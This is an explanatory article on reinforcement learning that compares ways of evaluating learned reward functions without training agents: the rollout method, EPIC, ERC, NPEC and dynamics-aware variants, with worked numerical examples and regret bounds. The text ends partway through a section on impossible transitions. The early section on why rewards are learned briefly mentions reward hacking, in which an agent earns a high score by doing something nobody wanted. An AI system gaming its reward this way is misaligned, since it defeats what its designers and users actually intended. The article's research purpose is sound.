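# Evaluating reward functions without reinforcement learning, and the need for a ground-truth reward

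## Reward functions and how they are usually evaluated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The rule that sets the score is the reward function. It is easy to write for a board game, where a win can earn one point and a loss nothing. For most other tasks nobody knows how to write it, so researchers fit a reward function to human demonstrations or choices and then check whether it is any good. They usually do this by training an agent on it and observing what the agent does. Since 2020 researchers have also developed direct evaluation, which compares the learned reward function with another one without training an agent. Direct evaluation is often faster and can catch errors that do not show in an agent's behaviour. But it needs a reference reward function to compare against,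 and a trusted one is usually missing for tasks where the reward function has to be learned.

### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. This specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent, a distribution over starting states, and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state s' after the agent takes action a in state s. A single step (s, a, s') is called a transition, and the reward function R assigns it a number R(s, a, s'). A reward model is a reward function learned from data, usually a neural network.

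A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly with some randomness. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite even if the trajectory never ends. Chance can affect every step, so a policy's score is its expected return, the average return over the trajectories it might produce. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return, and a task can have several optimal policies.

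For example, a small task might have two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1", which always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5, and the reward function R gives a reward of 1 for arriving in state 1 and 0 for arriving in state 0. An agent that starts in state 0 and always chooses "go to 1" has a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If it alternates between the two states, it receives a reward of 1 on every other step, and its return is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … ≈ 1.33. If it always chooses "go to 0", its return is 0. R therefore ranks the three policies in that order, and "always go to 1" is optimal.

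Regret measures what a mistaken reward function costs. It is the return, under one reward, lost by following a policy chosen for another. Write G_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under R, and let π_R and π_R̂ be optimal policies for R and for a learned reward R̂. The regret is then

G_R(π_R) − G_R(π_R̂).

Suppose the learned reward function in the two-state task gives a positive reward for arriving in state 0. Its optimal policy stays in state 0, so the regret under R is 2 − 0 = 2, the worst possible. If the learned reward function instead assigns 7 to every arrival in state 1, all of those values are wrong, but the regret is zero because its optimal policy is also optimal under R.

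### Why people learn reward functions

Most research environments come with a reward function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a simulated walker whose reward adds points for surviving and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for control effort. Practical tasks can seldom be scored with such a simple sum. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), points out that even pushing a peg into a hole requires a complicated reward, usually a learned one, when the robot has only camera pixels to go by. When a task involves other people, users may not be able to state their own preferences by introspection. A badly written reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high score by doing something nobody wanted.

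Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour by looking for one that would explain it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two basic difficulties with this method. First, many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, because people can do the same thing for different reasons, and observing more of that behaviour may not settle which one is right. Second, the method must assume some link between what people want and what they do. Most algorithms assume that people act nearly optimally and discount the future at a constant rate, but much behavioural research suggests that human discounting is hyperbolic, steep at first and flatter later.

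The other common source is preferences. A person looks at two trajectories, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. That is much less work than producing a good example by hand. To turn such choices into a reward function, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ over τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))).

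Equal returns give a probability of one half, and a return that is higher by 2 is preferred with a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. When the fitted model is then used to train a policy, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability. Preferences, like demonstrations, therefore leave some features of the reward undetermined, and two reward models that fit the choices equally well can differ in nearly every value they assign.

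### The rollout method

The standard way to test a learned reward is to train a policy on it, then run the policy to see how well it does. Gleave and colleagues named this the rollout method (a rollout is one run of a policy) and traced it back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. The evaluator may just watch the agent, but more often scores the run with a ground-truth reward, which is a reward function assumed to specify correctly what people want. Most practical tasks lack such a reward, though benchmark tasks have one. Yu and colleagues report that the approach is widely used, and that success rate and training speed are also measured.

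Researchers usually evaluate a reward function by training a policy on it with reinforcement learning and then evaluating the policy. This method is appealing because the policy is what will eventually act in the world. However, it takes a lot of compute, and it can make a good reward function look bad or a bad one look good.

Gleave and colleagues timed policy training as a way to compare five reward functions on PointMass, a toy task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the middle. Training one policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, took 16 minutes and 23 seconds on a workstation. Three runs for each reward, to average out luck, bring the total to a little over four hours. Their EPIC distance, which compares reward functions directly, gave a usable answer in 17 seconds, though a more precise estimate with more samples and 30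 repetitions took 1 hour and 52 minutes. PointMass is about as easy as any control task, and policy training takes much longer on harder ones.

Getting reinforcement learning to work also takes effort. In the slides for their paper, Gleave and colleagues list the choices that a rollout evaluation requires, including the algorithm, learning rate, batch size and number of training steps. EPIC needs a set of transitions and a number of samples.

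Testing a reward function by running a policy trained on it can be slow or risky. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) gives the examples of humanoid robots and computationally intensive physics simulators. In the RLHF loop it describes, engineers must train and run a new policy every time the reward model changes. In driving or medicine, this kind of testing may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) observes that nobody can responsibly deploy an experimental policy in these settings just to find out whether its reward was sound. Training is also a burden with language models, and *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for their reward models, is meant to predict performance in use without full training runs.

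Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from data that other policies collected, without running the new policy. It is still an indirect way to evaluate a reward function, because it evaluates a policy trained on that reward, and a poor result could be due to either the training or the reward.

A **false negative** occurs when the learned reward matches what the user wants, but training fails to find a policy that does well on it. The evaluator sees poor behaviour and rejects a good reward. Work on language models suggests that fixing bugs and training for longer would not prevent every such case.

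In RLHF, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole output is the action. Training uses policy gradient methods, which gradually shift probability towards outputs with above-average reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the speed of training depends on reward variance, which is how widely the rewards spread over the outputs the policy is already likely to produce. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand multiplies the bound by ten.

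A reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can still be poor for training, because it may give almost the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, leaving almost no gradient to follow. Razin and colleagues proved that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the ground-truth reward arbitrarily slowly compared with another model that gets almost every pair wrong. The proof covers a simplified policy with one adjustable number per output, but in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they also found cases where training on a learned reward model gave better results than training on the ground-truth reward.

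*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way a correct reward can perform worse than a faulty one. Suppose the starting policy often produces a mediocre output and rarely produces the best one. Policy gradient weights each output by its current probability, so the mediocre output, which is still better than average, can gain probability first and keep the policy near it for an arbitrarily long time. A faulty reward that scores the mediocre output low prevents this, and the true reward can then rise faster than it would have under direct optimisation. The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple class of policies. Within those limits, the rollout method can rank a wrong reward function above the right one after a fixed amount of training.

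A **false positive** is the opposite error, accepting a bad reward because the agent happened to behave well. Gleave and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. During the test the agent correctly goes to A, so the evaluator finds no problem. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

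Suppose the user values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and the agent makes a single choice. While A is available, the agent chooses it and the regret is 2 − 2 = 0. Once A is gone, the agent chooses C even though B is better, so the regret is 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible with the two remaining options. The reward function was wrong from the start, but no number of runs in the original environment would have revealed the error, because a rollout only tests the parts of the reward that determine what the agent does there.

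A change less drastic than the loss of a state can also make the optimal policies for two reward functions differ. The same paper describes two reward functions for a small grid, one of which includes a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. When every move succeeds, the same policy is optimal for both. When the agent sometimes slips sideways, the optimal policy for the cliff reward gives up a point of reward to stay well away from the edge, while the optimal policy for the other does not. An evaluator who had tested only the case without slipping could have concluded that the two reward functions were equivalent.

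A partial fix is to train a second policy in a changed environment, such as a maze with one wall moved, and judge the reward there as well. Some researchers on inverse reinforcement learning have done this. It exposes some bad rewards, but each new environment requires another training run, and the agent may still end up working in an environment that differs from all those tested.

How much the faults of rollout evaluation matter depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between learning a reward to imitate someone and learning it to understand what that person wants. For imitation, the inferred reward need not be true as long as it produces the right behaviour, so a rollout is a fair test. Shang and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can judge a reward for training apart from the starting policy and learning algorithm that will be used with it. An engineer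 who has fixed the starting policy, algorithm and environment may reasonably trust a rollout over any distance between reward functions. The case for direct evaluation is strongest when the reward has to work in conditions beyond those of the test, or when the aim is to learn whether it captures someone's preferences at all.

### Why the numbers cannot simply be subtracted

The obvious way to evaluate a learned reward function directly is to measure how far its values are from those of a reference reward. The usual measure is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all transitions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that this distance can be large when two rewards rank policies the same way and small when they rank them in opposite ways.

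For the reward function R from the two-state task, the L2 distance between R and 100R is 99√2, or about 140. Yet every return under 100R is exactly 100 times the return under R, so the two rank all policies the same way. With a small positive ε, say 0.01, εR and −εR are only 0.02√2 apart, or about 0.03, but they rank policies in opposite orders: an agent trained on −εR will stay out of state 1. Shrinking ε makes the distance as small as one likes, but the rankings remain opposite.

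Rescaling both reward functions to the same overall size before comparing them would handle these examples, but it would not handle potential shaping, a less obvious change that alters individual reward values without changing the optimal policies.

### Changes that leave the optimal policies alone

Positive scaling multiplies a reward function by a constant λ > 0. All returns grow or shrink by the same factor, and the order of the policies stays the same. A constant shift adds the same number c to the reward of every transition. If trajectories never end, this adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, which again favours no policy over another. (If the agent could end the task early the shift would matter, because a bonus for each step is a reason to linger.)

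Potential shaping starts from a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds the term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward:

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Engineers use shaping to speed up learning. A reward that pays only at the goal gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from, and a potential that rises towards the goal supplies encouragement on the way. What makes it safe is a telescoping sum. Along a trajectory of T steps, the shaping terms add up to

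[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) from the first bracket cancels with −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As T grows, the first term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to gravity, where the energy needed to move between two points depends on the points and not on the path.

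In the two-state task, let Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 2. With γ = 0.5 the figures are:

| Transition | R | Shaping term 0.5Φ(s') − Φ(s) | R' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| 1→0 | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

The difference in return between the two policies is the same under R and R', even though R' rewards entering state 1, penalizes leaving it, and gives zero reward for staying there. From state 0, "always go to 1" has a return of 2 and "always go to 0" has a return of 0 under both rewards. From state 1, the two policies have returns of 2 and 0 under R, and of 0 and −2 under R'. The regret for choosing the wrong policy is therefore 2 whichever reward the evaluator uses. Yet the L2 distance between R and R' is √6 (about 2.45), while R is only √2 (about 1.41) from a reward that is zero everywhere. Scaling R and R' to length 1 does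 not help much, because they are still a distance of 1 apart, half the maximum of 2 that separates a reward from its exact opposite.

The penalty for leaving state 1 is essential. Suppose an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for moving from state 0 to state 1, with no penalty for going back. Starting from state 0, an agent that moves to state 1 and stays there has a return of 4 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 5. An agent that keeps moving back and forth has a return of 4 + 1 + 0.25 + …, about 5.33, so this becomes the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

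They also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, positive scaling and potential shaping are the only changes certain to preserve the optimal policies. Any other change will produce suboptimal policies in some environment. Adding a constant c to every reward is a form of shaping, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. In the two-state task, for example, setting Φ = −2 everywhere adds 1 to each reward. Jenner and colleagues later showed that shaping remains the only safe addition even if some transitions are known to be impossible, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. Someone who knows the actual transition probabilities can also make changes that are harmless in that environment but harmful in others.

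### Pseudometrics and coverage

A useful distance between reward functions should therefore be zero for R and 100R, and zero for R and R'. This rules out a metric, the usual mathematical notion of distance, because a metric is zero only between identical objects. A pseudometric relaxes only that condition. It must still give zero between any object and itself, be symmetric, so that d(x, y) = d(y, x), and obey the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). The triangle inequality helps when the ground-truth reward is hard to obtain. If an easily obtained stand-in is within 0.05 of the ground truth, and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, then the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the ground truth, so the two need not be compared directly.

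Evaluators must also choose which transitions to compare the reward functions on. The two-state task has only four transitions, so they can check them all, but a robot has far too many. They therefore sample from a coverage distribution, a probability distribution over transitions that determines how much weight each one gets. It might come from an agent acting at random, an expert, or a mixture of the two.

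The choice of coverage distribution can decide the result. If the distribution for the two-state task contains only the transitions that end in state 0, R is zero on all of them, and no measure could distinguish R from −R or from a reward that is always zero. Holding back part of the training data as a test set does not solve the problem. As Skalse and colleagues note, good agreement on the test set holds only for similar data, and an agent that optimises the learned reward will move into other parts of the task, where that reward may be wrong.

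The rollout method has a similar weakness, since it covers only the transitions that the trained policy visits. In direct evaluation, the evaluator at least chooses the coverage openly, but no choice suits every case. Gleave and colleagues warn that narrow coverage makes reward functions look more alike than they are, because it leaves out transitions where they differ. Broad coverage makes them look less alike, because it also counts disagreements about transitions that an agent will rarely or never make.

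## EPIC: comparing rewards after removing shaping and scale

Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, is a distance between reward functions that ignores potential shaping, constant shifts and positive scaling. Gleave and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and believed it was the first way to quantify the quality of a reward function without training a policy. EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping. It then measures how strongly the two canonical forms correlate over a coverage distribution, and this correlation is unaffected by positive scaling or constant shifts. The distance ranges from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1.

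### The canonical form

The evaluator chooses a distribution over states, D_S, and a distribution over actions, D_A. Let S and S' be two independent random states from D_S, and let A be a random action from D_A. The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γE[R(s', A, S')] − E[R(s, A, S')] − γE[R(S, A, S')],

where E stands for the average over whatever is in capitals. E[R(s, A, S')] is the average reward for a step that starts in s, when both the action and the next state are random. E[R(s', A, S')] is the same average for a step that starts in s'. E[R(S, A, S')] averages over starting states as well, so it is one number for the whole task.

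Now suppose that someone shapes R with a potential Φ, and write Φ̄ for the average potential under D_S. Shaping changes all four terms:

| Term in C(R) | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| +γE[R(s', A, S')] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | Φ(s) − γΦ̄ |
| −γE[R(S, A, S')] | γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄ |

The right-hand column sums to zero. The average over steps from s' removes the potential of the next state, and the average over steps from s removes the potential of the current one. Each average leaves a constant, and the last term cancels both constants. R and its shaped version therefore have the same canonical form for any potential and any choice of D_S and D_A.

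Canonicalising a reward does not change its optimal policies either. If m(x) is the average reward for a step from state x, the formula adds γm(s') − m(s) to R, which is potential shaping with m as the potential, and subtracts a constant. In their slides, Gleave and colleagues describe the canonical form as the shaped and shifted version of R in which the mean reward for leaving any state is zero.

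### The Pearson distance

For the second step, the evaluator takes transitions from the coverage distribution and looks up both canonical rewards on each of them. The Pearson correlation ρ of the two sets of values is 1 if one set is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one is a negative multiple of the other plus a constant. The EPIC distance is

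D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Identical canonical forms have distance 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

The square root makes D satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose rewards X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, Y and Z also have 0.5, and X and Z have −0.5. Using 1 − ρ as the distance would put X and Z 1.5 apart, but the distances from X to Y and from Y to Z would add up to only 1. With the square root, those two distances are 0.5 each and X and Z are 0.87 apart, so the inequality holds. If the evaluator shifts and rescales each set of values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, D is also half the root-mean-square difference between them.

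EPIC is undefined for a reward whose canonical form is constant, because correlation with a constant is undefined. This happens when a reward consists only of shaping, in which case all policies are equally good under it.

### The two-state example

In the two-state task, a good distance should be zero between R and its shaped version R', because they have the same optimal policy. It should be well above zero between R and a reward B that adds to R the unpenalised bonus of 3 for moving from state 0 to state 1, because that bonus changes the optimal policy.

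Let D_S, D_A and the coverage distribution all be uniform. Under R, the average reward for a step is 0.5 from either state, so the canonical form is R + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25, or R − 0.5. Under R', a step from state 0 earns (0 + 2)/2 = 1 on average, a step from state 1 earns (−2 + 0)/2 = −1, and the overall average is 0. The canonical value of the transition 0→1 is then 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The same sums for the other transitions and for B give:

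| Transition | R | R' | B | C(R) | C(R') | C(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.625 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.625 |
| 1→0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Without canonicalisation, R and R' have a correlation of 0.71 and a Pearson distance of about 0.38, while R and B have a correlation of 0.76 and a distance of about 0.34. Correlation alone therefore ranks the harmless R' as further from R than the harmful B. After canonicalisation, R and R' are identical, so their EPIC distance is 0. B stays at about 0.35 from R because no potential can produce a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly.

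The averages in the formula cover every combination of state, action and next state, including impossible ones, such as choosing "go to 0" and arriving in state 1. This is harmless here because the reward R gives for an arrival doesn't depend on the action. But a learned reward can be badly wrong on impossible transitions, so Wulfe and colleagues designed a different canonical form.

### Estimating the distance from samples

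An evaluator can compute EPIC exactly for a small task. For a large one, Gleave and colleagues estimate it from two batches of samples. One batch holds transitions from the coverage distribution, and the other holds pairs (x, u) of a state from D_S and an action from D_A. For each transition (s, a, s') in the first batch, the evaluator averages each of R(s', u, x) and R(s, u, x) over all the pairs in the second, with x as the next state. These two means estimate the averages in the formula that depend on s' and s. The evaluator can leave out the last term of the formula because it is the same for every transition, and adding a constant doesn't change the Pearson distance.

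The number of reward look-ups grows with the product of the two batch sizes. The 17-second run on PointMass used 4,096 samples in each batch and about 17 million look-ups, while the slower run used 32,768 in each and about a billion. The larger batches narrowed the widest 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.006. Even the larger run needed only 65,536 environment steps, since nearly all the work is reward look-ups. These are fast with a small network, but would take much longer with a reward model that takes a second per look-up.

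The evaluator still has to choose D_S and D_A. In their control tasks, Gleave and colleagues took both from the coverage data, using whatever states and actions occurred there. Shaping cancels under any choice, but errors in a learned reward do not. If the reward is wrong by λ on a single transition from x to x' under action u, the averages carry the error into the canonical values of other transitions. Gleave and colleagues proved that the adjustment made by canonicalisation changes by at most

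λ(1 + γD_S(x)) D_A(u) D_S(x').

With nine states, five actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.99, an error of 1 changes the adjustment by at most 0.025. If D_S instead puts half its weight on x and half on x', and D_A always picks u, the maximum change is 0.75. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad distributions because they reduce the effect of isolated errors.

### Two simpler distances

No other direct distance existed to compare EPIC with, so Gleave and colleagues devised two baselines. **Episode return correlation** (ERC) is the simpler one. The evaluator collects a set of trajectories, computes each one's return under both rewards, and takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. Earlier researchers had drawn scatter plots of returns under two rewards, and ERC summarizes such a plot as a single number.

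Shaping doesn't affect ERC if all trajectories are infinite and start in the same state, because it then changes every return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). If the starting state varies, so does this amount, and a large enough potential outweighs the original returns.

In the two-state task, suppose that an agent starts in either state and then follows either "always go to 1" or "always go to 0", which makes four equally likely trajectories. Take one copy of R shaped with Φ(1) = 20 and another shaped with Φ(1) = −20, with Φ(0) = 0 in both cases. The returns are:

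| Start and policy | R | R shaped with +20 | R shaped with −20 | −R shaped with +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, always go to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 0, always go to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, always go to 1 | 2 | −18 | 22 | −22 |
| 1, always go to 0 | 0 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

The two shaped copies of R have the same optimal policies, but their returns have a correlation of −0.98, and the ERC distance between them is 0.995, almost the maximum. R and −R rank policies in opposite orders, but when both are shaped with the potential of +20, their returns have a correlation of 0.98, and the ERC distance between them is 0.10. EPIC gives a distance of 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

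This also happens with less extreme potentials. In PointMass, which has random starting positions, ERC gave a distance of 0.56 between a sparse reward and a shaped version of it, while EPIC correctly placed them within 0.001 of each other. ERC is quick and easy to program, though, and it can reflect similarities that EPIC does not. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between rewards for running and for backflipping in every combination. ERC gave a lower distance when both rewards were for moving in the same direction. Gleave and colleagues consider ERC attractive in some circumstances but warn against using it alone.

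**Nearest point in equivalence class** (NPEC) compares R_A with R_B by searching all positive rescalings and shapings of R_A for the version closest to R_B. It measures closeness by Lᵖ distance, which is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the absolute differences over the coverage distribution. This distance still depends on the scale of R_B, so doubling R_B doubles it. Rescaling both rewards freely would not fix this, because both could shrink towards zero and every distance would vanish. NPEC instead divides by the distance from R_B to the nearest reward that consists only of shaping, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

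NPEC treats its two arguments differently, so the distance can depend on their order. Gleave and colleagues prove this with a two-state task in which the agent never changes state and γ = 1. Shaping then adds Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 and can be ignored. Let R_A be 0 in one state and 2 in the other, let R_B be 1 in both, and let p = 1, so that distances are average absolute differences. Both rewards are at distance 1 from the zero reward.

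Halving R_A brings it closest to R_B. The result is 0 and 1 against a target of 1 and 1, an average difference of ½. Multiplying R_B by λ to approximate R_A leaves differences of λ and 2 − λ from the target values of 0 and 2. These average 1 for every λ up to 2, and the average is higher for larger λ. NPEC is therefore ½ in one direction and 1 in the other, so it is not a pseudometric. The asymmetry depends on how the differences are averaged. With p = 2, NPEC for this pair is 0.71 in both directions.

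The search is a greater practical problem. For most tasks the evaluator has to use gradient descent, with a neural network as the potential, and may not find the best match. The numerator and denominator can then both be too large, so the quotient can be too high or too low. On the equivalent PointMass rewards, NPEC gave 0.58 instead of 0, and in harder tasks it often gave values above 1, which is impossible for the exact distance. EPIC avoids the search because its formula computes the canonical form directly.

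### Path and Cliff

The small grid with the cliff has three rows and three columns, and the agent can stay where it is or move in four directions. The rewards with and without the cliff, which Gleave and colleagues call Cliff and Path, have the same optimal policy only if moves never slip. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Two other rewards on the same grid, Sparse and Dense, differ only by scaling and shaping, so the EPIC distance between them is 0, even though their heatmaps look quite different.

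Gleave and colleagues computed these figures exactly, using uniform distributions over states and actions and a coverage distribution that gives equal weight to each of the 45 state–action pairs. EPIC's formula doesn't include a transition model, so with the same distributions the distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27 whether or not the grid is slippery. That distance is a useful warning for someone who might use the reward on a slippery grid, but the difference it measures doesn't matter to someone certain that the agent will never slip.

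### The regret bound

A distance of 0.27 has no obvious meaning in terms of behaviour. Gleave and colleagues supply a link by proving that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B in a task with finitely many states and actions. The regret under R_A from following π_B instead of π_A is then at most

16K‖R_A‖₂D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and K depends on the coverage distribution. At every time step, each of the two policies makes each transition with some probability, and K times the coverage probability of that transition must be at least as large. If π_B makes a certain move with probability 0.9 at some step and the coverage distribution gives that move a probability of 0.01, K must be at least 90. If the coverage distribution leaves the move out altogether, no K is large enough and the theorem does not apply.

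The proof starts by dividing each canonical form by its root-mean-square size. This doesn't change the optimal policies, and the average absolute difference between the two rescaled rewards is at most 2D. By the coverage condition, a policy encounters on average at most K times as much disagreement per step as the coverage distribution contains, so the discounted total over a trajectory is at most 2KD/(1 − γ). Comparing the two optimal policies uses this limit once for each policy, so their returns under the rescaled R_A differ by at most 4KD/(1 − γ). To undo the rescaling, the proof multiplies that bound by the size of the canonical form of R_A, which is at most 4‖R_A‖₂.

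As D goes to zero, so does the regret. The roles of R_A and R_B are interchangeable, so a small distance also limits the regret under R_B. The bound holds for any transition model and starting distribution, including those of untested environments, as long as the coverage condition is met. Uniform coverage over all combinations of state, action and next state always meets this condition, with K no greater than the number of combinations.

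For tasks with continuous states, Gleave and colleagues also assume that rewards change no faster than a fixed rate from one transition to a nearby one. An optimal policy may follow a thin path to which the coverage distribution gives zero probability, and without this limit, the reward could change arbitrarily along that path without affecting the EPIC distance. The bound then replaces K with a measure of how far probability has to move to turn the coverage distribution into the one that the policy produces.

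### How tight the bound is

The gridworld has nine states and five actions, so there are 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 combinations of state, action and next state. Under uniform coverage, each has a probability of 1/405. If the agent starts in a known state and its moves never fail, its first transition has probability 1, so K is 405.

In the proof, the size of the reward, ‖R‖₂, is the root-mean-square reward over the sampling distribution, not a sum over transitions. So it can never exceed max|R|, the largest absolute reward, and equals it only if every transition's reward has the same absolute value, for example if every reward is 1 or −1. In that case the bound is 16 × 405 × max|R| × D/(1 − γ).

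Returns lie between −max|R|/(1 − γ) and max|R|/(1 − γ), so regret can never exceed 2max|R|/(1 − γ). The theorem's bound is informative only if it is lower than this, which requires 6,480D to be less than 2, or D to be below 1/3,240 (about 0.0003). This corresponds to a correlation above 0.9999998 between the two canonical rewards.

The threshold is only slightly higher for a more typical reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving in one goal state and 0 otherwise. The root-mean-square reward is then ⅓, and returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the threshold is 1/2,160. The bound can easily be tightened. The canonical form consists of R minus its average for each starting state, and a discounted average for the next state. The first part is no larger than ‖R‖₂ and the second adds at most γ‖R‖₂, so the final factor of 4 in the proof can be 1 + γ, which is less than 2. This halves the bound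 and raises the threshold for rewards of equal size from 1/3,240 to about 1/1,620.

The bound is loose mostly because of K, which allows for a policy that goes straight to the transition where the two rewards differ most. Gleave and colleagues suggest leaving out unlikely or impossible transitions to make K smaller. On the gridworld, that would leave 45 possible moves and raise the original threshold to 1/360, which is still almost 100 times smaller than the distance between Path and Cliff. But the proof treats the EPIC distance as a root-mean-square difference between rescaled canonical rewards, and Skalse and colleagues point out that this holds only if the coverage distribution matches the one used for canonicalisation. The canonicalisation distribution draws the next state independently of the current state and action, so it cannot be restricted to possible moves.

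In the two-state task, an agent trained on B moves back and forth between the states. Its return under R from state 0 is 1.33, and the best possible is 2, so its true regret is 0.67. With K = 8, ‖R‖₂ = 0.71, D = 0.35 and 1/(1 − γ) = 2, the bound is about 63, although no policy in this task can have a regret above 2.

The theorem therefore guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but it does not give a useful bound on regret at a distance of 0.1 or 0.3. Only experiments can show whether distances of that size predict how well a trained policy performs. Skalse and colleagues separately object that the theorem bounds the wrong kind of regret.

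### Why a large distance may cost nothing

EPIC distance gives no lower bound on regret. The Path and Cliff rewards are 0.27 apart, but on a grid where moves never slip, optimizing either one in place of the other causes no regret. Gleave and colleagues argue that any reward distance meant to apply in arbitrary environments has this limitation, because in some environments the agent's choices make no difference.

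Suppose that in the two-state task a coin flip decides the next state, whatever action the agent takes. Each step earns 0.5 on average under R, so every policy has an expected return of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. Under −R every policy has an expected return of −1. All policies are therefore optimal for both rewards, and an agent trained on −R has zero regret under R, even though the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 1. If a positive distance guaranteed some minimum regret in every environment, the distance between R and −R would have to be zero. Such a distance would be useless in the original task, where an agent trained on −R earns none of the reward available under R.

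The argument applies only to distances that must work for all environments. A distance that uses one environment's transition model can account for which choices matter there, but it requires knowing or sampling that model. EPIC does not use a transition model, so a large EPIC distance means that two rewards disagree somewhere on the coverage distribution, but that disagreement may never affect an agent's return.

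## DARD and SRRD: comparing rewards on transitions that can occur

EPIC's canonical form averages a reward over every combination of state, action and next state, which causes two problems. Many combinations can never happen (a robot cannot cross a room in one step, for example), and a learned reward has arbitrary values there because its training data contained nothing similar. Other combinations could happen but are missing from the evaluator's data. Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) addresses the first problem by using a transition model to choose which rewards to look up. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) introduced Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for data in which most transitions are missing. Both methods keep EPIC's Pearson distance and change only the canonical form.

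### Impossible transitions

Let W be a reward for the two-state task that equals R on the four possible transitions. On the impossible ones, where the agent arrives in a state other than the one its action selects, W is 4 if the agent starts in state 1 and 0 if it starts in state 0. Every policy has the same return under R and W, so a distance meant for this task should be zero between them.

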